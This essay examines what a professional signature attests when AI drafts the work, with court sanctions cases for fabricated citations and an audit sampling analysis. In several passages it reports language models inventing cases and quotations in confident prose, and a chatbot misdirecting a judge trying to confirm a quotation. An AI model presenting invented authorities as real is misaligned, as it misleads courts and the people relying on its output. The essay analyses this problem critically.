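# Professional sign-off on AI-produced work that no machine can check

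## What a professional signature asserts

A professional signature is an attestation, a statement by an identifiable person or institution that a piece of work meets some standard, on which other people can then rely. Lawyers sign court papers, audit firms sign opinions on company accounts, engineers seal drawings and doctors sign notes. The signatory answers for the work. Few signatories have ever verified every part of what they sign, and the people who rely on them mostly know it. A language model, a program that generates text in response to instructions, can now draft much of a brief or a report in minutes, and the signature on that work looks the same as it did before such models existed.

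In January 2026 the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, filed a brief that a senior partner had signed and a generative AI tool had helped write. The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) recounts what followed. Five days later the other side pointed out invented quotations and legal propositions with no basis. The next day the partner wrote to the court, acknowledged the use of the AI tool, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's citation check, and submitted a corrected brief. The new version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but still misdescribed the cases. In November the court fined the partner $2,500 and did not penalize his firm, according to Krebs's *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (2026).

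In January, the judge evidently could not tell from the name at the bottom of the brief that its contents were true.

### Authority, inquiry and someone to answer

By signing a brief, a lawyer first asserts the authority to file it. The current federal rule on signing court papers, which Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* reproduces, requires a court to strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission. A person could meet that signature requirement without reading the paper.

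A signature also asserts that the signer has done some work. Under the federal rule, and Delaware's similar one, a lawyer who presents a paper certifies that its legal contentions are warranted, to the best of a belief formed after a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer is therefore vouching for the inquiry as well as the contentions. Earlier versions of the federal rule had the signer certify expressly to having read the paper. According to the notes in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the drafting committee dropped those words as unnecessary because the remaining duties "obviously require" reading it.

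Lastly, the name gave the court somebody to pursue. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the individual signer could be sanctioned, and not his firm, because the rule was meant to impress on him a personal responsibility that he could not delegate. Justice Marshall, dissenting, wrote that the signature also gives the court one person who can answer questions about a paper, since disputes over it often arise months or years after filing. The rule has since changed so that a firm normally shares the responsibility, but the name still serves both purposes.

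Authority, inquiry and answerability usually come together, so readers seldom have reason to separate them, but a signature can carry one without the others. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawyer who let other people use his electronic filing credentials for papers that he did not write, review or authorize. The papers appeared to have his authority, but he had made no inquiry into them. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer took responsibility for the false legal authorities in a brief, although by his own account he had received it at the last minute and had little time to check it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the magistrate judge found all three lawyers on the brief in breach of their conduct rules but fined only the other two.

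A digital signature establishes only that the holder of a secret key committed to a particular text. *Witnessd* (2026) points out that the holder could have generated the text with a language model and signed every intermediate version of it.

Most professional signatures do not claim authorship. Readers don't assume that a senior partner who signs a brief wrote it. *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for archiving research that people and AI systems write together, argues that where an AI system produces the substance and a person makes small corrections, it is false to call the person's signature a claim of authorship. Such a signature is properly read as approval. For lawyers and engineers this changes nothing, since their signatures only ever conveyed approval. For scientists, whose signatures normally claim authorship, it means the signature conveys much less.

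How much a signatory claims differs from one profession to the next.

| Signed work | What the signatory claims | What the signatory does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | After reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments are warranted and the factual ones have, or will likely have, evidence behind them | That the client is right, or that the signer wrote the paper |
| Audit opinion | The financial statements, taken as a whole, are fair in all material respects, meaning free of errors large enough to change a user's decision | That every figure is correct, or that the company is a good investment |
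| Engineering seal | The engineer had responsible charge of the design, meaning direct control and professional knowledge of it | That the engineer personally drew every sheet, or that the builder will follow the drawings |
| Clinical note | The entry is the clinician's own record of what happened and what the clinician concluded | That the diagnosis is correct |
| Scientific authorship | The author contributed to the work and will answer for it | That the findings are true, or that each author repeated the others' analyses |
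| Code sign-off | In many open-source projects, the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence | That the code is correct or secure |

### Why a name can stand in for proof

A reader would rather have proof, but proof is hard to obtain, and the reader is usually the person least able to obtain it. The signatory can check more easily, and has a reason to check if they will suffer for a false statement. So a reader who knows nothing about the subject can still infer something from the signatory's willingness to sign.

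*Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991) shows why a judge might give a signed claim more weight, and why a signature is weak evidence that the claim is true. Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch competitors who copied. It asked for an emergency order against one competitor and supported the request with five signed statements under seal, so the judge had to weigh them without hearing the other side. The U.S. Supreme Court held that signing "denotes merit", and observed that a judge might plausibly give some extra weight to allegations when the company making them risks a penalty if they are baseless. In this case they were baseless. The judge's law clerk spent one hour telephoning the businesses in the ten supposedly false entries and found that nine contained no false information. Business Guides lost its suit and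 paid $13,865.66. It was useful for the judge to know who would be penalized if the allegations were wrong, but the clerk's calls were better evidence of whether they were.

The inference assumes that the penalty is large enough to matter to the signer and that the signer could tell sound work from unsound by examining it. AI drafting mainly casts doubt on the second assumption.

For some questions, software can supply the proof instead. A mechanical check is a test that software can run to a definite yes or no, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a column of figures adds up. The corrected brief in *Leiske* shows the limit of such checks. A program that searched the cited cases for each quotation would have caught the invented ones in the January version. The corrected version removed the quotation marks, so the same program would have had nothing to search for, even though the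 brief still misdescribed the cases.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives the general reason. It distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool examines, and the verdict the tool returns. A well-tested tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but not the step from claim to artefact. The paper's main example is Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if the formal statement follows from the axioms. If an AI system translates a theorem into Lean's language and turns "odd" into "prime", the formal statement still compiles, but a proof of it proves something the author never said.

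The same gap exists in more ordinary work. Structural software computes the stresses in a beam from the loads and soil values that someone entered. An engineer determines whether those values describe the site by going there or by trusting someone who went. A records system can confirm that a clinical note has text under every heading, but not that the doctor examined the patient's knee.

A second AI system could read the cited case and report whether it supports the sentence, perhaps more reliably than a tired associate. But that report is another judgment that somebody has to decide to trust, and it lacks the yes-or-no character of the mechanical check. Eigner and colleagues go further, arguing that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a check addressed the author's claim, because two systems that misread the claim in the same way will agree. That seems too strong, since agreement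 counts for something if their errors are even partly independent. However, a signatory rarely knows how independent they are. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in the *Flycatcher* trademark case who put a brief through three rounds of AI review. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 did not exist, which an ordinary database search would have revealed.

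Eigner and colleagues report a proof by Bastounis and others that no algorithm can always tell when a translation into formal mathematics is unfaithful. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often software would go wrong on an ordinary brief. It also doesn't show that people are better than software at detecting unfaithful translations. A person is needed when a sentence has two readings and someone must say which one was meant. For example, the figure in "the largest value is 0.37" could be exact or rounded, and only the person making the claim can decide which.

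### Relying on work that somebody else did

Long before AI, professionals signed work they had not fully verified. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the general standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, the partner in charge of an audit assigns the work, supervises the team, and determines that the significant judgments are appropriate and rest on sufficient evidence. Nobody expects the partner to recount the stock, and the opinion claims only reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence short of certainty. In *Pavelic*, Justice Scalia wrote that a signing attorney must personally conclude that a paper is sound and cannot leave this to "some trusted subordinate," but associates went on doing the research.

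Four conditions made such reliance reasonable. First, the signatory knew how competent the helper was, from the helper's qualifications and from watching the helper work. Second, the signatory supervised the work and could ask questions while it was under way. Third, a reviewer could use working papers to trace a figure to its source. The reform that produced *AS 1000* also shortened the time auditors have to assemble these papers (Federal Register, 2024). Fourth, the errors were of familiar kinds, so an experienced reviewer knew where to look.

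In *Business Guides*, the company's lawyers had relied on their client for the list of seeds. The magistrate recommended no sanction against them for the first filing, since the client was sophisticated and the matter appeared urgent. Then the client's research director discovered, after a few minutes' work, that three of the ten seeds were wrong. In the magistrate's view, lawyers and client alike should then have looked into the other seven. Reliance that is reasonable at first can therefore become unreasonable after a warning. It also mattered that the parties could eventually trace the errors to a procedure and an assumption. A sales representative had compared the directory with questionnaires from the listed businesses and had assumed that the questionnaires were accurate, when other employees had corrected mistakes in them.

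AI drafting most undermines the condition about familiar errors. A junior lawyer who doesn't understand the question will often write a thin or hesitant memo, but will very rarely invent a case complete with court and page number. A language model may invent one in the same confident prose as its correct passages, so a reviewer who checks only the weak writing will look in the wrong places. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, claims that AI output receives less scrutiny because it looks polished. The claim is plausible, but he doesn't test it. Some AI drafts do contain obvious signs of their origin. One of the New York filings made with the lawyer's borrowed credentials still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", which better editing would have removed.

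It is also harder to know how competent a model is, because it can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, and a new version may replace it between one brief and the next. Relying on a source requires some idea of where it is weak. A good average doesn't provide that, even though the average AI draft may well be better than one by junior staff. Nor can the signatory simply treat the model as ordinary professional software. Eigner and colleagues would accept a tool as a checker only if it has, among other requirements, documented behaviour, a record of validation and fixed versions that allow a run to be repeated. A general-purpose chatbot that summarises case law has trouble meeting those requirements, and it also has no professional licence that could be revoked.

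AI-produced work can still have working papers, but they record less. A log of prompts and replies doesn't show whether anybody opened the sources. Supervision is the condition that AI changes least, since the signatory can still set the task, read the result and send it back, though in practice they may not.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a lawyer generated an outline with AI tools and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who used it in a brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. Lawyers have always relied on colleagues' outlines because they trusted the colleagues' competence, but this lawyer had not done the research himself, so his competence was little evidence of its quality. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports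 that the special master at first believed the brief's citations and "almost" put them into an order. He sanctioned the two firms jointly for $31,100 but spared the individual lawyers, calling the episode a "collective debacle", according to the ABA Journal.

### Signing without review

Under much of professional liability law, a signatory must check work with the care that a reasonably competent member of the profession would take in the same circumstances. Sincerity is not enough to meet this standard of care, which changes as competent professionals learn more. A lawyer who did not know that language models invent cases perhaps had an excuse in early 2023, but it is hard to see how one could have it now.

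Signatories fall short of the standard in more than one way. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A signatory with this bias may well read the draft and may sincerely believe that reading it was a review, though whether accountable reviewers behave this way is a question for experiment. Another is nominal attestation, a signature given without the review it implies. The New York lawyer who lent out his credentials is a pure case. Nominal attestation doesn't require AI, but AI makes it more tempting by producing drafts that look finished.

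*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper, uses the term "unowned judgment" for cases where someone is formally responsible for a judgment but nobody can answer questions about the reasoning behind it. For example, a scientist reviewing a paper for a journal may submit objections that a model wrote, having read them all and found nothing to disagree with, and still be unable to explain or defend them. A record of which sentences the model wrote wouldn't show whether the reviewer owns the judgment, because a reviewer can properly adopt a model's criticism after assessing it independently. Ye proposes identifying the judgments that a person must be able to explain and asking for the explanation.

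A signed document looks the same whether or not the signer reviewed it carefully. In *Flycatcher*, the judge had to hold a sanctions conference and put the lawyer under oath. The lawyer, by his own account, had never personally checked the citations.

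## Deciding how much checking is enough: the financial audit

Audit partners, like lawyers, sign for work that nobody has checked in full. A large company may record millions of transactions in a year, and its auditors examine only a small fraction. But auditors have to decide how much checking would justify the signature, and they must document their important judgments well enough for an experienced outsider to follow. No other profession has set out so explicitly how to vouch for partly checked work, and some of the method is arithmetic.

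### Reasonable assurance and materiality

IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, publishes auditing standards that many countries use. Under its *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The auditor does this by gathering enough evidence to reduce audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong, to an "acceptably low level". The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, uses almost the same definition of reasonable assurance in AS 1000, and neither definition includes a percentage.

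Absolute assurance is impossible partly because accounts contain estimates. Nobody knows at the year end exactly what it will cost to finish a half-built hospital, and several figures may be defensible. Auditors also depend on what the company gives them. They have no power to search its offices, and IFAC doesn't expect them to be experts at authenticating documents. Accounts lose their value if the audit takes too long, but an auditor may not skip a procedure that has no substitute merely because it is difficult or expensive. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, justifies testing only a sample by comparing the cost of examining everything with the harm that a wrong conclusion would do. If that comparison doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything.

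Materiality determines which errors count. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British audit regulator's standard on materiality, gives five percent of pre-tax profit as a possible threshold for a manufacturer. If a manufacturer earns $30 million before tax, its auditor might treat $1.5 million as material, but would plan the testing around a lower figure, perhaps $1 million, because small errors can add up and some will escape notice. This lower figure is called performance materiality, and setting it takes judgment.

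An auditor may decide that an error below the size threshold is material because of its nature or how it came about. The FRC accepts that auditors cannot practicably design tests to catch every such error.

### The audit risk model

To decide how much evidence is enough, auditors often break audit risk into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no controls over it. It is higher for a complicated estimate than for rent. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. The first two belong to the company, so the auditor can assess them but can't change them. Detection risk depends on the auditor's work, so the auditor solves for it.

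Take a target audit risk of 5%. The auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk and sets it at 100%. The company's controls, in the auditor's view, would catch a material error about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Then:

detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

The auditor therefore needs tests that would miss a material error no more than one time in ten.

Suppose an auditor is testing a balance of $20 million owed by customers and can tolerate an overstatement of up to $1 million. A common method is monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor picks individual dollars at random and examines the invoice each one belongs to. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook for audits of US government bodies, explains that every dollar has an equal chance of selection. A $200,000 invoice is therefore a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $2,000 one.

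Suppose the balance is overstated by $1 million because some invoices are entirely false. This is the hardest form to find, since partly false invoices would spread the same $1 million over more invoices and the auditor would be more likely to pick one. One dollar in twenty is false, so a randomly chosen dollar has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance that *n* chosen dollars all miss it is 0.95 to the power *n*, or roughly e^(−*n*/20). To bring this down to 10%, *n* must be at least 2.303 × 20 = 46.06, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10, so the auditor tests 47 items. The exact formula gives 45, so the approximation errs on the safe side.

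The sample size depends mainly on the ratio of the balance to the tolerable error and on how much assurance the auditor needs from the sample. The number of invoices hardly affects it, unless there are very few. An auditor needs about 47 selections whether the $20 million consists of two thousand invoices or two million.

An auditor can accept more risk that the sample will miss an error if other tests would probably have found it first. The PCAOB splits detection risk into the chance that the other tests miss the error and the chance that the sample then misses it too. With the target still at 5% and inherent risk still at 100%, the same balance might need 60 selections or only 12.

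| Control risk | Chance that other tests miss the error | Risk allowed for the sample | Selections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no other tests) | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 100% (no other tests) | 10% | 47 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 33 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 12 |

Many of the other tests compare a recorded figure with an independent estimate. In an example from GAO, an auditor expects interest expense of $80 million, based on average loans of $1 billion at 8%, but the company has recorded $95 million. Managers say they borrowed more and rates went up. The auditor can't accept this because it explains the direction of the difference but not its size. The managers then work out that the average rate was 9% and the average loan balance was $50 million higher, which accounts for $14.5 million of the $15 million difference. The auditor accepts the figure only after confirming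 the details from the lenders' letters and loan statements.

The sample sizes are precise numbers, but they depend on risk assessments that IFAC describes as professional judgment rather than precise measurement. The PCAOB also cautions that the model leaves out some factors that affect risk. An auditor who is short of time can cut the sample from 60 to 47 by rating the company's controls more highly. As a safeguard, the auditor is supposed to test those controls before relying on them. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate, for example, could rely on a control that passed all 60 tests but not on one that failed two of them.

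### What the opinion then claims

If all 47 selections prove genuine, the auditor can say that a $1 million overstatement would have shown up in at least nine samples out of ten. This doesn't mean that the balance has a 90% chance of being right, or that a 5% audit risk makes 5% of approved balances wrong. If the example's assumptions held exactly for 1,000 balances, 500 would still be materially wrong after the companies' controls had been applied. The auditors would catch 450 of these and miss 50, which is 5% of the original 1,000. But they would approve 550 balances altogether, and the 50 wrong ones are 9% of those. In practice the share should be a good deal lower, because the 100% figure for inherent risk is deliberately pessimistic, but we can't calculate how much lower from the model.

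A single fictitious invoice would have changed the conclusion. Each of the 47 selections represents about $425,000 of the balance, so one would suggest an overstatement of about that amount. After allowing for sampling error, the auditor could no longer rule out an overstatement of roughly $1.7 million at the same level of confidence, and would have to do more work or propose a correction.

By signing the opinion, the auditor does not promise that the company will survive or that its managers run it efficiently. IFAC adds that finding a material misstatement later does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. That seems fair, because even a proper audit will sometimes miss one. But an outsider can't easily tell an unlucky audit from a bad one without seeing the working papers, which usually only a regulator or a court can obtain.

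### Signed opinions that failed

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for years. The Financial Times reported that for at least three years EY had not obtained confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash, and had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

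The failure was in the source of the evidence. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the cash was in a handful of accounts and any auditor would have tested all of them. Auditors may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, but IFAC also tells them to be sceptical when there are signs of possible fraud and the only support for a material amount is a single document of a kind that is easy to fake.

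Estimates were central to the collapse of the British contractor Carillion in January 2018. A contractor's profit for the year depends on what its managers think unfinished projects will cost, which auditors cannot confirm from invoices. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits, finding that the auditors had failed to respond to repeated signs that the core business was losing money and had not properly challenged management's judgments. KPMG had collected a good deal of evidence but accepted the company's interpretation of it. The FRC also fined the partner who led the later audits £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years.

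BF Borgers, an American audit firm, skipped much of its audit work. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over failures in audits and reviews that companies had used in more than 1,500 filings. On the owner's instructions, staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had reviewed and approved the work. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*, a law firm's summary of the case, adds that one employee used several usernames to sign off all the working papers within seconds of each other.

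In its order, the SEC counted at least 1,625 filings and disclosures, including 1,039 quarterly filings. According to the law firm King & Spalding, that total is the number that lacked the required second review. Borgers's audit firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers himself $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC as accountants. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

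This was nominal attestation on a very large scale, disguised by forged review records. Calculating detection risk is worthless if nobody performs the tests. The case also shows that working papers can be unreliable evidence of review. Copied papers are fairly easy to spot by comparing one year's file with the next, but a language model could write new papers for every client, including plausible minutes of meetings that nobody held.

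Regulators' inspections give some idea of how common lesser failures are. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before, the firm had signed without enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. For the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these rates do not describe audits in general, and the accounts in a deficient audit may still be correct. Even so, 20% is high for the best-resourced firms in a profession with such detailed rules about when to sign.

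### AI in audit work

Audit firms now use AI for some checks. One kind of tool scores every entry in a company's ledger for signs of error or fraud so that staff can investigate the most suspicious, and another extracts figures from contracts and invoices. Firms adopted generative AI more cautiously. When PCAOB staff asked about it in 2024, firms mostly described administrative and research uses, and said that the people using the tools remained responsible for the results.

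A tool that examines every entry removes the risk of an unlucky sample but leaves what auditors call nonsampling risk, which covers every other way of missing an error. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure was wrong or the auditor didn't recognise the error. For instance, asking customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will never reveal debts that the company left out. At Wirecard, software that matched every cash balance to a document from the trustee would presumably have found a match each time.

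The partner's duties are the same whether or not the team used AI. The PCAOB (2024) adopted AS 1000 to replace general standards it had taken over from the accounting profession in 2003, but the new standard does not mention AI. A partner should still give a clean opinion only if sufficient evidence supports it, and the PCAOB expects auditors not to settle for evidence that is "less than persuasive". An AI tool's finding that a contract contains nothing unusual is hard to call persuasive unless the partner has some idea how often the tool misses unusual terms.

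In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest British audit firms approve AI and other automated tools. It found that the firms tested and certified tools before letting staff use them, but were not formally monitoring the tools' effect on audit quality. Any figures they kept mostly showed how much staff used the tools. Without results from real audits, a partner who cuts back other testing because of an AI tool is guessing at the tool's detection risk.

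An AI tool converted the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* into a web page, and the FRC put a notice at the top stating that no human had verified the conversion and that readers should go to the original PDF for the official version. This is a sensible way to publish unchecked AI output because the FRC does not vouch for the conversion, but an auditor cannot sign an opinion without vouching for it.

### Applying the model to AI-drafted text

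The model requires a defined population to sample, a way to measure error, and risks that someone can estimate. Some AI-produced work meets these conditions. Suppose an AI system summarises 2,000 leases for a property company, and a manager has to sign off on the summaries. The company has a complete list of the leases, and a reviewer can compare any summary with its lease and mark it right or wrong. If a random sample of 60 contains no errors, the manager can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the summaries are wrong.

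However, up to 100 wrong summaries may remain. Auditors can accept undetected errors because the errors are in money and the reader mostly cares about the total. Lease errors don't add up in this way, and a tenant who misses the date for ending a lease because its summary was wrong isn't helped by the other 1,999 summaries. The sampling formula divides by the tolerable error, so as that error shrinks towards zero, the sample grows until it includes every summary. Sampling also makes little sense for the citations in a brief, because a court will treat a fabricated citation as material by nature, even if it is one line in forty pages.

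Next, suppose the AI system writes a single long report advising the company whether to sell the buildings. It's no longer clear what population a reviewer should sample from. They could sample sentences, but the worst mistake may be an inference that connects two true sentences, or something the report leaves out. Auditors can't find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones, so they start from records where the missing items would appear, such as payments made after the year end. Similarly, a reviewer could research part of the question independently and then check whether the draft covers what they find. This is good practice, but it uses up some of the time the AI system saved.

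Reviewers usually read the passages that look doubtful. Auditors do something similar when they pick out unusual transactions. GAO allows this, but the results apply only to the items picked, not to the rest.

The biggest difficulty, and the hardest to see in auditors' arithmetic, is the assumption that a reviewer who looks at an error will recognise it. When the PCAOB works out sample sizes, it treats nonsampling risk, which includes the risk of failing to recognise an error, as negligible given good planning and supervision. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 70% of the errors they look at. The 47 selections in the worked example would then miss a $1 million overstatement about 19% of the time instead of 10%, and the auditor would need 66 selections to get back to the 10% target. These figures also assume that the reviewer misses errors at random. Adding selections would not help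 if the reviewer could not recognise a certain kind of error at all.

A signatory who doesn't know how often an AI model makes mistakes can set inherent risk at 100%, as the auditor did in the example. Credit for controls is harder to justify. Suppose a second AI system checks the draft and catches half of the errors. The risk calculation then has to use the human reviewer's catch rate on the errors the second system missed. Those may well be the most plausible ones, so a catch rate measured on ordinary errors would be too optimistic.

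European regulators have applied the model outside accounting. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms must undergo independent audits, and the rules for those audits use inherent, control and detection risk. *Doing Audits Right* (2025), a paper on sampling in these audits, recommends drawing multiple samples and documenting how the auditor chose them. It also notes that detection risk can rise when auditors can't access a platform's data. The categories help auditors organise the work, but multiplying the three risks means much less than in a financial audit, because a platform's effect on its users has no obvious equivalent of tolerable misstatement in dollars.

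A signatory can still borrow the way auditors divide an account balance. They examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, and sample the rest. For an AI-drafted report, this would mean checking every citation, every quotation and every figure that the conclusion depends on, and sampling the background material. The reasoning doesn't fit in either group, so somebody competent has to read it from beginning to end.

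## Signing a court filing

A lawyer who signs a brief must check every earlier decision it relies on, whereas an auditor may sign an opinion without examining most of the client's invoices. A brief rarely cites more than a few dozen decisions, and anyone with a legal database can look them up. One invented case can be enough for a sanction. In American federal trial courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and many states have a similar rule.

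### What Rule 11(b) makes a signer certify

A lawyer who presents a paper to the court vouches for its legal and factual contentions after a reasonable inquiry. The legal contentions may rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that any denials of the other side's factual claims have a basis. Presenting a paper includes relying on it later, so a lawyer who learns that a cited case is invented and keeps relying on it breaks the rule again.

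What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, such as the two mentioned by the committee that rewrote the rule in 1983: the time available and whether the signer had depended on another lawyer. That seems to let signers rely on others to some extent, but judges have allowed very little of this for citations, presumably because looking up a case takes minutes.

Judges don't read Rule 11 as excusing a lawyer who attaches a false citation to a correct statement of law. A literal reading might excuse the lawyer, since the rule is about contentions and doesn't mention citations, and existing law does support the contention. This situation arose in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, where a brief credited an appeals court with words that came from the Supreme Court. The judge agreed that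 the statement of law was not incorrect. *Moulder v. Davis School* (2026) is one of many decisions holding that a fake opinion is not "existing law", and in *Leiske*, the Delaware case, the court rejected the partner's argument that his propositions were at least consistent with general principles. I think most readers would agree with the judges, because a court uses the citation to decide whether the proposition is correct.

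The signer can't delegate the duty. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) ordered the partner to explain himself and wrote that a lawyer cannot discharge the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". If reliance were a defence, a signer could avoid responsibility by choosing a careless helper who had certified nothing to the court.

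According to The Legal 500, the final *Leiske* decision accepted that lawyers routinely and properly leave citation checks to paralegals and junior colleagues. But a signer who knowingly puts AI-generated text into a draft must ensure that somebody has reviewed the authorities and that the authorities support the propositions they are cited for. This wording seems to allow someone else to do the reading, provided the signer takes the blame if that person does it badly or not at all.

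### Carelessness and bad faith

In *Business Guides*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the test is objective, and noted that the 1983 committee had deliberately removed the earlier subjective test. A lawyer who sincerely believes in an invented case therefore breaks the rule if a competent lawyer would have looked it up. In a Pennsylvania case reported by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a lawyer argued that a reasonable attorney would have filed the same motion because the other side had refused to confer with him about travel fees. The judge replied that the proper question was whether the lawyer should have known that his citations were wrong.

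Some courts require a higher level of fault when a judge initiates sanctions. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first send the signer the motion and wait 21 days, during which the signer can withdraw the offending paper. A judge who initiates sanctions gives no such grace period. Partly for this reason, federal courts in New York require subjective bad faith in these cases, meaning that the lawyer knew the paper was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

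Two rulings from the same week differ on whether a judge must find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer for false citations. Both judges had raised the matter themselves. On 5 February 2026 the New York judge in *Flycatcher* held that she had to find subjective bad faith, and she did find it. The National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* reports that three days earlier the Kansas judge in *Lexos* treated the failure to verify as the violation, whatever the intent. A careless first offender might therefore be sanctioned in Kansas but not in New York. The difference matters less once someone points out the false citations, because a lawyer who then does nothing can hardly claim good faith.

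*James Stokes v. Markel American Insurance Co* (Bibas, 2026) notes that Rule 11 lets a court award the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asked for sanctions. A court acting on its own motion may impose a penalty under the rule, but judges who want to award fees anyway turn to other powers.

### Checking a citation in order

A lawyer can check each citation by answering six questions, starting with the cheapest. If the case doesn't exist, the other five don't arise.

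| Question | What settles it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Database lookup | The citation may belong to some other case |
| Is it the case that the brief names? | Database lookup, comparing name, court and date | The quotation may be invented |
| Is the quotation there? | Text search of the decision | The words may come from a dissent or concern something else |
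| Does the cited page support the sentence? | A lawyer reads the page | The rest of the decision may point the other way |
| Does the case stand for the proposition? | A lawyer reads the decision | A later court may have overruled it |
| Is it still good law? | A citator finds later decisions, and a lawyer reads them | The brief may omit a more important case |

The *Lexos* brief cited a case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, that did not exist. The docket number it gave belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge reading the brief had presided over. The brief also cited a real case with the wrong page, court and year. Several quotations did not appear in the decisions the lawyers attributed them to.

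Quotations are easy to search for. In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) searched a database of all state and federal decisions for a suspicious quotation and found it only in the motion itself. When the judge asked ChatGPT for a Delaware decision with the same quotation, it directed her to another case. Asking a chatbot to confirm a citation therefore does not count as looking it up.

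The reading steps are harder. The *Lexos* lawyers cited *Liquid Dynamics* to show that an expert may testify despite having used a partly incorrect interpretation of a patent. The case is real, and the appeals court did allow one expert's opinion. But in a footnote, the court also approved excluding other expert evidence because it rested on an impermissible interpretation. Someone skimming for a helpful passage could easily miss that. Software might flag the footnote, but a lawyer has to decide whether it defeats the argument.

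A citator is a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that criticise or overrule it. The flag alone doesn't show whether the case is still good law on a particular point, because a court may overrule one part of a case and leave the rest intact. In a law journal article on Rule 11 and AI, Rodriguez (2026) includes citations to overruled cases among the typical signs of AI drafting.

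In a New York case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge distinguished fabricated citations from other citation errors. He counted a citation as fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not where the lawyer had cited it and had nothing to do with her point. He did not count wrong page numbers, wrong case names or misdescribed holdings, although he called the misdescribed holdings grossly misleading. The lawyer had sworn that her usual process included manually checking every citation against the primary sources. The judge concluded that no such check had happened, since it would have exposed each fabrication instantly, and fined her $2,500.

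### What failed in the leading cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first of these cases to attract wide attention, a New York lawyer's brief failed at the first question, whether the cited cases exist. It cited seven that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on its panel. He normally sits on a different appeals court but occasionally sits on the one named, so even an expert might have found the detail plausible. The judge in *Mata* found bad faith because the lawyers kept defending the cases after their opponent had said they didn't exist.

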